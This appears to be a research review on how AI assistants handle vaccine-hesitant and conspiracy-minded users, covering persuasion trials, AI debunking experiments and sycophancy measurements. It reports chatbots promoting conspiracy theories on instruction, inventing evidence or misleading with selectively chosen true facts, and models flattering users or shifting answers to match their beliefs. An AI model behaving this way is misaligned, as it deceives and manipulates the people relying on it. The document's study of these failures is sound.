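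In Washington State, Nora Henrikson and colleagues trained doctors instead. They randomly assigned clinics to a 45-minute session on talking to hesitant parents or to no training, and followed mothers of newborns at those clinics. The doctors learned to ask about concerns, acknowledge them and then give advice, which is simpler than full motivational interviewing. In Colorado, Amanda Dempsey and colleagues randomised primary care practices. Staff at half of them learned to recommend the HPV vaccine as a matter of course and to switch to motivational interviewing if a parent hesitated. HPV, the human papillomavirus, causes most cervical cancers and some others. The trained practices also got fact sheets, pictures of the diseases, a website for parents and a decision aid.

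| Trial | People | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gagneur, first study | 2,389 babies | Vaccination at 7 months | 7.3 percentage points higher with the interview |
| Gagneur, later study | 1,223 mothers | Intention, before and after | Rose from 78% to 90% |
| Henrikson, 2015 | 347 mothers | Hesitancy after 6 months | No detectable effect |
| Dempsey, 2018 | 43,132 adolescents | First dose of HPV vaccine | Rose 9.5 points more than in the other practices |

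Gagneur's first study and Dempsey's trial are valuable because they counted vaccinations. But Gagneur's first study didn't assign families at random, so the two groups of babies may have differed in other ways. In Gagneur's later study, mothers answered the second questionnaire minutes after a friendly conversation about vaccines, when some would have wanted to please the interviewer. Dempsey's trial was randomised and large, but the practices received five things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from listening.

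Henrikson's result doesn't show that listening fails, because the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Only about one mother in ten was hesitant at the start, or roughly 40 in the whole trial, and hesitancy fell in both groups as the babies got older. The 45 minutes of training also may not have changed how the doctors talked. Cunningham-Erves, Wilkins and colleagues (2023) raise a similar concern about HPV in *Development of a Tailored Mobile Phone–Based Intervention to Facilitate Parent-Child Communication*. They warn that these methods may not be enough to sway parents, because clinicians have little time and may lack the skill or confidence to use them.

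Researchers have begun building the method into software, which doesn't run short of time. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, Patkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an app in which an animated doctor talks to parents about the HPV vaccine. She asks permission, and if a parent isn't interested, she asks what the concern is, acknowledges it, invites the parent's own reasons in favour and finishes with a readiness ruler. Parents pick their replies from a menu, so the software doesn't have to interpret free text.

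The researchers planned to recruit 875 pairs of parents and children and to check who had been vaccinated within 16 months. Five months in, the US National Institutes of Health ended the grant, saying its policy was not to prioritise research into why people hesitate to be vaccinated. Only 21 pairs had finished the surveys. Their intentions moved in the hoped-for direction, but with so few people the differences between groups could be due to chance. Parents found the app very easy to use and wanted to continue with the doctor. Their trust in her averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly neutral, so a good listener's manner wasn't enough by itself to make parents trust the character.

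### Opening as if the answer were yes

Dempsey's staff opened with what researchers call a presumptive statement, in which the clinician announces the vaccine as the normal next step: "She's due for two vaccines today." In a participatory opening, the clinician instead asks a question such as "What would you like to do about vaccines?" The presumptive statement makes vaccination the default, so a parent with no strong objection doesn't need to do anything.

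The paediatrician Douglas Opel and colleagues videotaped 111 discussions between clinicians and parents. About half the parents were hesitant. 26% of parents resisted after a presumptive opening, compared with 83% after a participatory one. Clinicians choose their own openings and may well be more tentative with parents they expect to refuse, which would exaggerate the effect. A randomised trial by Noel Brewer and colleagues in 30 North Carolina clinics found a smaller effect. In clinics where staff were trained to announce the HPV vaccine, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who started it rose by 5.4 percentage points more than in untrained clinics. Training staff to open with a conversation made no clear difference.

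Brewer's trial suggests that more discussion is not always better, at least for parents who would have agreed anyway. Opel has since designed a trial in Washington and Colorado that combines the two methods, with a presumptive opening for everyone and motivational interviewing for parents who resist. Its main outcome is how many days hesitant parents' children are overdue for vaccines.

An assistant can't simply copy the presumptive opening. A clinician uses it to start a conversation when the vaccine is ready and the child has an appointment. The father starts the conversation himself by asking a question, and "she's due for her MMR" doesn't answer it. He would feel that the assistant had skipped his question and assumed a decision he hasn't made. The technique also works by making it easier to say nothing than to object, which doesn't help when the user has already typed an objection.

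In a later analysis of recorded visits, Opel's group found that parents were more likely to accept vaccines after a presumptive opening but less likely to rate the visit highly. A doctor might reasonably accept the lower rating, since the child is now protected and she will see the family again. If an assistant irritates the father, no vaccination makes up for it, and he may not ask another question.

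The participatory opening doesn't suit him either. If he asks whether vaccines cause autism and the assistant replies "What have you heard?", it follows the nurse's script but evades his question. The nurse can begin by asking because the mother hasn't asked her anything.

### Three minutes with a chatbot

Several groups have tested whether a chatbot can do better than a leaflet. The strictest comparison is *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform* standard messaging (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain. Their children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, hadn't had it. Before the trial, the parents put the chance of vaccinating their child within a year at 28 out of 100 on average.

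The researchers randomly assigned each parent to one of four conditions. Some saw no message. Some read about 600 words of public health material from their own country, which for Americans was a CDC text. The rest talked to one of two chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. One answered in the model's usual style, with longer replies and bullet points. The other was instructed to be conversational and keep every reply under three sentences. The researchers instructed both chatbots to persuade the parent and told them which concern that parent had ranked highest. Parents read or chatted for at least three minutes.

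The next table shows how much higher parents' intention was than in the group that saw no message, in points out of 100.

| | Straight afterwards | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government text | about 12 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 10.3 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 7.1 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

The conversational chatbot did worse than the text from the start. The chatbot in the usual style roughly matched the text at first, and parents found it more empathetic and spent over a minute longer with it. But they rated the text as more effective, and only the text's effect clearly lasted. The version of the trial published in JAMA Network Open in June 2026, with nearly 1,300 parents, had the same conclusion. In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026), the senior researcher,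 Sharath Chandra Guntuku, says that comparing a chatbot with nothing "isn't really a fair test".

The text may have worked better in the trial than it would at home, because parents had to keep it on the screen for three minutes, and many people who open a government web page leave much sooner. It's also not clear why a text's effect should last longer than that of a chat that covered similar ground at similar length. One possible reason is that a fixed text may be better organised, while a conversation follows whatever the parent brings up. Sehgal and colleagues found that parents whose chats contained more evidence and more talk of safety ended up with lower intentions to vaccinate. But parents with more doubts would have asked for more of both, so this doesn't show that evidence lowers intentions.

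Another language model rated how closely the chatbots had followed motivational interviewing. It gave them high marks overall, judging them good at sharing information, middling at open questions and reflection, and poor at summing up. If those ratings are right, chatbots can produce many of the sentences the method calls for without getting the lasting results that Gagneur reported. But nobody checked the ratings against human judges, and the three-minute conversations were much shorter than those with mothers in the Quebec wards.

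Other trials have had results more favourable to chatbots. An American preprint by Xu and colleagues found that a chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by about four points more than a CDC brochure did. But parents spent an average of twelve minutes with the chatbot, and had to spend only one on the brochure. In China, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave parents of schoolgirls two weeks' access to a chatbot. About 7% of them vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment in that time, compared with about 2% of parents who got nothing. The chatbot changed parents' behaviour, but a leaflet or a reminder might have done so too. Trust in AI is also more than twice as high in China as in the countries where Sehgal and colleagues ran their trial.

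### From intention to the clinic

Neither the text nor the chatbots in Sehgal and colleagues' trial increased the number of children vaccinated within 45 days. An increase would have been surprising, because the parents were estimating their chances over a whole year. If the text's seven-point gain turned fully into vaccinations, spread evenly over the year, it would add about one child in every hundred by day 45. With fewer than 200 parents left in each group by then, that is one or two families, far too few to detect. The messages may therefore have affected behaviour, but nobody has seen such an effect.

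A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. Sehgal and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that pooled 88 randomised trials of ways to get people vaccinated. Neither giving information nor correcting misinformation had a detectable effect on vaccination rates. Incentives and easier access to vaccines worked best. Many people who miss vaccinations have no particular objection to them but forget or can't get time off work, and evidence about vaccines doesn't help with either problem.

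For an average member of the public, an accurate answer about autism probably does little to change whether a child gets vaccinated. But the father has a specific false belief that bears on his decision, and trials that send everybody the same information would tend to hide an effect on people like him. Even so, a developer should justify answering his question on the grounds that he asked and the answer is known, rather than by pointing to vaccination rates. Once he has decided, an assistant can also help with practical matters, such as finding a clinic that is open on Saturdays or explaining what the vaccine costs.

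### What a stranger's question changes

The nurses and doctors in these trials had advantages that an assistant lacks. Parents rate their child's own doctor as their most trusted source on vaccine safety. The Quebec interviewers were usually strangers to the mothers, but they worked in the hospital where the baby had just been born, and a mother could see who was talking to her. The father has no such reasons to trust an assistant, which is why he is testing it. *A feasibility trial of parent HPV vaccine reminders and phone-based motivational interviewing* found that parents were willing to discuss the vaccine in depth by phone, so meeting in person may not be essential. That study was too small to show whether the calls led to more vaccinations.

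Clinicians can also wait until a parent is ready to hear the answer. A mother who refuses a vaccine when her baby is two months old will be back at four months, and a doctor who listened well the first time can raise the subject again. In Opel's recordings, nearly half of the parents who resisted at first agreed when the clinician persisted. An assistant may have only one message in which to be useful, and it can't call a parent two weeks later when the effect has worn off, so it has to put the answer first.

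Also, every trial team wanted parents to vaccinate and measured success that way, while the father wants to know whether something is true. Motivational interviewing leaves the choice to the parent, but it isn't neutral. The nurse asks the mother why she didn't say three, knowing the reply will favour the vaccine. Most parents would probably not mind this from a nurse whose job is to protect children from disease. But an assistant that used the readiness ruler on the father without saying why would be steering someone who had asked only for information.

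In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, the researchers told parents that they would be talking to a neutral, non-judgmental AI, but instructed the chatbots to persuade them. Researchers sometimes conceal a study's purpose so that participants don't adjust their answers to it, and an ethics board approved this study. A clinician who checked 50 of the chatbots' evidence-based replies found them all accurate. But if a public assistant misled the father about its purpose in the same way and he found out, he would be right to distrust it, even if its replies were accurate.

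An assistant can use several parts of the method without steering the person. It can give information in small amounts and check whether it has understood the person's concern. It can leave out frightening pictures and stories, which in the MMR trial made parents more anxious about the vaccine. It also needn't keep the conversation going for its own sake. A 600-word text did at least as well as a chat, and a written article did about as well as a chatbot against election rumours.

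The most useful part to borrow is probably the question that the nurse asks after sharing information. Suppose the father reads the assistant's answer about autism and writes back that it may be right, but he still doesn't want his daughter to have the vaccine. Sending more autism studies would repeat the mistake of the MMR correction. The assistant could reply:

> It's your decision, and people weigh up other things besides autism. What bothers you most about the vaccine now? If it's side effects, I can tell you which ones it does cause and how common each is. If it's having several injections on one day, or not trusting the people who recommend it, I can go through what's known about that.

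He can say that he has no particular worry and just doesn't like it, and the assistant should then drop the subject. If he names a worry, the assistant should answer it to the same standard as his first question. Some of his worries may be justified, since MMR does have side effects, and a nurse who wanted only to raise his score on the ruler might be tempted to rush through them.

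## AI conversations that weaken or strengthen conspiracy beliefs

In the HPV trial, chatbots did no better than a public health text. AI conversations have had larger effects on belief in conspiracy theories, which explain events as secret plots by powerful people. In these experiments, people write down what they believe and why, and the chatbot then responds to those reasons. Chatbots that argued for conspiracy theories strengthened belief about as much as chatbots that argued against them weakened it.

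### The original experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the method in two experiments with 2,190 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summed up the theory in a sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers analysed results only from people who gave it at least 50.

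The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating, and told it to persuade that person that the theory was unsupported. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. Afterwards everyone rated the same sentence again. The control group shows how much ratings would have changed without the persuasion, since people who happen to give a high rating once often give a lower one the next time.

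After talking with the AI, people's average belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. That is about 20% of the starting level. Most people still believed their theory, but less firmly, while 27% of those in the first experiment ended below 50. The conversations also reduced belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 election (by 10.6 points) and about COVID-19 (by 11.8 points).

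The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded. This persistence is unusual for a correction, and makes it less likely that people had lowered their ratings just to be agreeable.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims, taken from sample conversations on 11 subjects, and rated 127 true and one misleading. About two dozen participants had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and their belief in it didn't fall. That is reassuring, but the group was small.

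In 2026 *Science*, the journal that published the paper, issued an expression of concern, which warns readers of a possible problem while editors look into it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis hadn't applied the screening rules as the paper described them, and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 people, and the reduction is still about 20%. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

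### What makes the conversations work

The chatbot might have succeeded because of the facts it gave, because people thought a machine was neutral, or because it was patient and friendly. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 conspiracy believers.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
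|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the model to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Told the model to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the model's replies contained more stories and more discussion of how conspiracy beliefs hurt other people.

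A man might think the 2020 election was stolen because he saw a video of election workers in Atlanta pulling "suitcases" of ballots from under a table. A chatbot that argues without facts might tell him that this kind of suspicion divides families. One that uses facts could give him a reason to reconsider the video by telling him that investigators watched the full recording, which shows workers packing those ballots into ordinary containers earlier in the evening. It could add that Georgia then counted every paper ballot by hand, which would have exposed any that workers had scanned twice.

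The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, more than half of the standard effect, so it doesn't rule out smaller effects from the other changes. Telling people about the persuasive aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by a few points.

A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether a conversation is necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Of the three, the single message is most like the answer to a litmus-test question. But its recipients had already explained their reasons at length, while the father who asked a one-line question about autism hasn't said why he suspects vaccines. An assistant can address the most common reasons first and offer to look at his.

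In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations that answered each person's specific claim reduced belief more than simply stating that the claim was incorrect. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that the method also reduces beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice.

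### Whether the speaker matters

If facts are what reduce belief in conspiracy theories, it shouldn't matter much who presents them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o, telling some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected an AI, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

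In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result with people much more like the father. They recruited 554 British and American adults who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Belief fell by 7 points among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. People saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and felt it pushed them more.

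Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially when it comes to their health. But the researchers dropped 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human, and they couldn't drop comparable people from the AI group. If people who spot a trick are also harder to persuade, this would exaggerate the gap between the groups. The people they dropped were similar to those they kept in age, education and starting belief, but none of these measures suspicion.

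An honest assistant can't label itself as human anyway. Ballot and colleagues' result is still useful because it shows that facts from an AI can change the minds of vaccine sceptics who don't think the AI is neutral.

### When users think the AI is biased

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that a trade deficit makes a country poorer. Beforehand, the researchers made some participants suspicious by warning them that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the other party. The strongest warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

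On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop. People who got the strongest warning wrote more and argued more instead of disengaging, which fits Little and Nunnari's suggestion that motivated reasoning arises mainly when people are arguing. Warned participants were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, which may matter more than the smaller drop in agreement when someone asks a litmus-test question.

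People who already distrust AI also respond less. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with a drop in belief about two points larger. Costello and colleagues still estimated a drop of 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average.

In their 2024 paper, Costello and colleagues found that AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs by a smaller amount among people who trusted institutions less. Their statistical model still predicted a fall of at least 6.6 points for every type of participant, but they didn't give a separate figure for people with very low institutional trust.

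### People who never start the conversation

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) quotes the claim that the method works "even for people who strongly distrust AI", but those people had agreed to take a survey and typed their beliefs into it, mostly for money. The data don't include people who refuse to discuss the subject with a machine. Ballot and colleagues recruited only people who had used a chatbot before. Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot, and they hadn't tested people who are active in conspiracy groups.

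The researchers also put their chatbot on a public website, debunkbot.com, which had more than 10,000 visitors a week at its busiest. According to *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025), the vast majority left without completing a conversation. This suggests that the effects found in paid participants would be smaller outside a study. To use invented numbers, if a conversation lowers belief by 12 points among the quarter of people who finish it, and the rest don't change, the average fall among everyone who starts is 3 points. The dropout rate doesn't measure how many believers refuse, though, because many visitors had probably read about the site in the news and just wanted to see it.

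The father did ask the assistant a question, so he isn't quite one of the missing people. But nobody is paying him to read the answer or reply to it twice. None of these experiments measured whether people came back on their own with another question, and Marks and colleagues' experiment with shapes suggests that some would rather consult a source that agrees with them.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

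*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. The researchers chose unsure people because committed believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare the two kinds of argument fairly. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories false.

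The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, they used newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
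|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbots increased some people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as they reduced other people's. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary GPT-4o argued for the theories almost every time the researchers told it to.

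GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against a theory when the researchers told it to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies hadn't done so. All these models now have successors, which may behave differently.

By some measures, chatbots were more persuasive when they argued against a conspiracy theory than when they argued for it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation. The share willing to publish a post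 supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by less than 10 points, if at all, after one argued for it.

### Misleading people with true statements

Instructing the model to use only true claims cut the promotion of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and had no clear effect on debunking. Part of the cut came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory as instructed, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

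In the remaining conversations, the model still had 64% of the ordinary version's effect. It did this mostly by choosing accurate facts that sounded suspicious and leaving out the context. Some of the Facebook stories about vaccines misled people in the same way.

The comparison between newer models suggests that a chatbot's persuasiveness doesn't come from lying. When promoting theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time, Grok 4 82% and Claude Opus 4.6 only 41%, yet Claude raised belief the most. This is only a hint, because the models differ in many other ways. But it means a developer can't make an assistant safe just by checking whether each sentence is true.

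### How well corrections worked

After the final ratings, the researchers told participants when a chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. With the ordinary GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

This is encouraging because it suggests the new beliefs were not firmly held, but the conditions were ideal for correcting them. The correction came within minutes and included an admission that the first chatbot had deceived them, which would make anyone doubt what it had said. When an assistant misleads someone at home, they get no such notice and may repeat the claim for months before hearing a rebuttal, if they ever hear one.

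### What persuasion and trust can't show

A developer might test two versions of an assistant and keep the one that changes more minds. In the first two experiments, that test could not have distinguished a chatbot that debunked false theories from one that promoted them.

Asking users whether they trust the assistant wouldn't have helped either. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot promoted a conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among those whose chatbot debunked one. People also thought the promoting chatbot made better arguments and gave them more new information, and they considered the two about equally unbiased. The difference in trust was small, and in the second experiment it could have been due to chance. One sentence in the paper says that debunking raised trust more when all four experiments are pooled, but the abstract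 and discussion say the reverse, so that sentence is probably a mistake.

Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the chatbot that promoted those theories was partly agreeing with them. The father's test has the same weakness, because an assistant can pass it by telling him what he hopes to hear or by arguing well, and a dishonest assistant could do both.

Trust also makes people easier to mislead. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, by about 5 points for each standard deviation of trust. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade. An assistant that wins the father's trust when they discuss autism will therefore have more influence on what he does about his daughter's fever, whether its advice is good or bad. Its developer needs to measure accuracy separately from trust and persuasion.

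### Whether an assistant should try to persuade

There is a serious case for trying to weaken conspiracy beliefs, because false beliefs can hurt people who don't hold them. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) notes that the theory that 5G masts spread the coronavirus led to scores of arson attacks in Europe and North America in 2020. Researchers have since tested AI conversations on theories that are only days old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes a study of 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, and Uko reports that such conversations can work before a theory becomes entrenched. If eight minutes of conversation can weaken a dangerous belief for two months, it seems negligent for an assistant to state the facts once and stop.

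One objection is that the assistant has to be right about which beliefs are false. In 2020, an assistant that relied on officials to decide this would have tried to talk people out of the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and it might have succeeded. The objection is strong for open questions and very recent events, but much weaker for claims that vaccines cause autism or that the 2020 election was stolen, where the evidence has been clear for years.

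Another objection, which applies even when the assistant is right, is that the father asked a question and didn't ask anyone to change his mind. An assistant meant to weaken his belief has a reason to leave out whatever might strengthen it, such as the more limited evidence on some vaccines for young babies. It would then be misleading him with true statements, even if the purpose was good. Whoever controls the assistant could also use this skill to do harm, and most of the models in the table would have allowed that.

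People who favour persuasion can reply that no answer is neutral. Telling a believer that the Danish study found no link will push him away from his belief, whatever the assistant intends, and the choice of which study to mention also influences what he will think. They can also argue that persuasion needn't be secret, since belief still fell by 9.1 points when researchers announced the aim in advance.

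An assistant can get the benefits of persuasion without aiming to persuade, because informing people also influences them, as those who favor persuasion rightly point out. In *Just the Facts*, the model that only tried to inform lowered belief by 11.6 points, against 10.9 for the one that tried to persuade. Given the uncertainty in that comparison, trying to persuade could lower belief by nearly 4 points more than informing does, or by almost 5 points less. That possible gain seems too small to justify giving an assistant a motive to slant its answers.

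When the model informed people in that experiment, it gave them facts and counterarguments that addressed their own reasons, not just a neutral list of views. An assistant that only informs can likewise tell the man with the Atlanta video that the election wasn't stolen and explain what the full recording shows.

Informing and persuading lead to different behaviour when a fact helps the other side or the user isn't convinced. An assistant that aims to inform would tell the man that judges dismissed many of Trump's lawsuits on procedural grounds, even though this might make him more suspicious. If he still doesn't believe it, an assistant that aims to persuade has failed and has to try something else, while one that aims to inform can ask whether a particular piece of evidence is bothering him, address it, and stop when he wants to.

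But if someone says he is going to burn down a phone mast, the assistant should openly urge him not to, and it can do that whatever he believes about 5G.

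## Listening without giving way: sycophancy, receptiveness and lecturing

An assistant that only tries to inform the father can still change its answer to please him, or scold him while giving the right answer. Making the assistant warmer so that it stops scolding may lead it to agree with false claims, and making it firmer to correct that may lead it to preach.

It helps to separate an answer's substance (its verdict, stated confidence and facts) from its manner, which is the wording around them. Sycophancy, as defined earlier, is a change of substance. Researchers often call it substantive sycophancy because many of them also study "social sycophancy", meaning warm or flattering wording that may leave the verdict unchanged.

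### Measuring a change of substance

One widely used test comes from a 2023 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) describes each item as a profile of a user with an opinion, followed by a multiple-choice question. The model counts as sycophantic if it picks the user's answer.

This score is hard to interpret, because a model may share the user's opinion anyway. Of the 300 political items in that paper's sample, 159 had liberal users and 141 had conservative ones. A model that ignored the user and always gave the liberal answer would still match the user's view on about 53% of the items, and so look sycophantic on them.

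A matched pair avoids this problem. The tester asks the same question twice and changes only the belief the user states:

- "I've read a lot about this and I'm sure the MMR vaccine causes autism. Does it?"
- "I've read a lot about this and I'm sure the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. Does it?"

Because a model's answers vary, the tester sends each version perhaps 50 times, always in a new conversation. Someone then scores every answer from 0 (the vaccine causes autism) to 10 (the evidence is strongly against it). If answers to the believer average 8.1 and answers to the other user average 9.6, the 1.5-point gap is the effect of the stated belief. A third version with no stated opinion shows which user the assistant adjusted its answers for. An average of 9.5 on this version would mean the assistant gave way to the believer, while 8.2 would mean it exaggerated to please the other user.

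The scores may not reflect an omission. Both answers might say "no" while only one mentions the Danish study, so the tester should also compare the facts each user got. Some differences are harmless, such as when the believer needs a sentence about the CDC's new page that the other user doesn't.

Another way to test an assistant is to push back on a correct answer. After the assistant says "no", the tester writes, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This contains no evidence, so the assistant shouldn't change its answer. But if the user shows that the assistant has misquoted a number, it should correct the number. A test that counted every change of mind as sycophancy would reward assistants for refusing to correct their mistakes.

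Invented users may also differ from real ones. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) uses participants' own chat histories instead. Each participant reads two explanations of a political topic, one the model wrote with access to their history and one it wrote without, and rates how closely each reflects their own views.

### Why training on approval produces agreement

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) explains how assistants learn to agree. After a model has learned to continue text and follow instructions, its developer has it write several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them. The developer uses these rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the assistant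 learns to agree as well as to be useful. The newspapers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's work similarly gain by printing what readers already believe.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Within days, users were posting screenshots of it praising bad ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication, and on April 28 OpenAI began to withdraw the update. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check.

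Ordinary users had liked the update in trials. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and it went with the users. The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test of whether people like it, though it doesn't prove that the ratings alone were to blame, because OpenAI changed several things at once.

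### When users reveal their beliefs

Several recent studies have measured how much a user's beliefs or politics change a model's answers. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with incorrect beliefs that users stated as opinions 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% depending on the model. The rate changed by less than five percentage points when users claimed to be beginners or experts, so apparent expertise explains little of the agreement. The models tested are now well over a year old.

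Timoneda tested newer models in 7,500 longer conversations. In each, a scripted user chatted about a subject, revealed a view on it, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The view was one of five on a scale, for example from strongly sceptical of climate science to strongly accepting of it. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10, where 10 was the scientific consensus. Only one of them scored a further test on vaccine safety. Timoneda reports the vaccine result as an average shift per step on the scale, so the last column below multiplies it by four to estimate the gap between users at the two extremes.

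| System | Climate answer to a strong sceptic | Climate answer to a strong accepter | Estimated gap on vaccine safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

Three of the six systems hardly changed their answers on either subject, so developers can build an assistant that holds to the evidence under such pressure. But a system that holds to the evidence on one settled question may not do so on another. DeepSeek's model gave climate sceptics the same answer as everybody else but gave vaccine sceptics a noticeably weaker one. Grok sided outright with climate sceptics in roughly a quarter of its answers to them. Gemma declined to take a position in about half of its answers to climate sceptics, which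 a sceptic could easily mistake for doubt about the science.

The systems adjusted their answers to the user's politics much more on abortion, where no evidence settles the answer. GPT-5.5 nearly always answered, and its average rating ranged from 8.4 for strongly liberal users to 4.8 for strongly conservative ones, on a scale where 10 meant legal in all cases. DeepSeek's model took no position in about three-quarters of its answers, but when it did take one, it told strong conservatives almost the opposite of what it told strong liberals. Scoring each refusal as a neutral 5 would make that model look moderate.

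Even a short label describing the user can greatly change the political opinions a model gives. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. With no label, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", this share fell to 14–43%. Calling the user a progressive Democrat raised it to only 85–93%.

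Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that the models flatter only conservatives, despite appearances. The answers already leaned left, so they had little room to move further left. When asked which answer an unlabelled user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time. Answers to the "neutral" version of a matched pair may therefore also reflect an assumption about the user.

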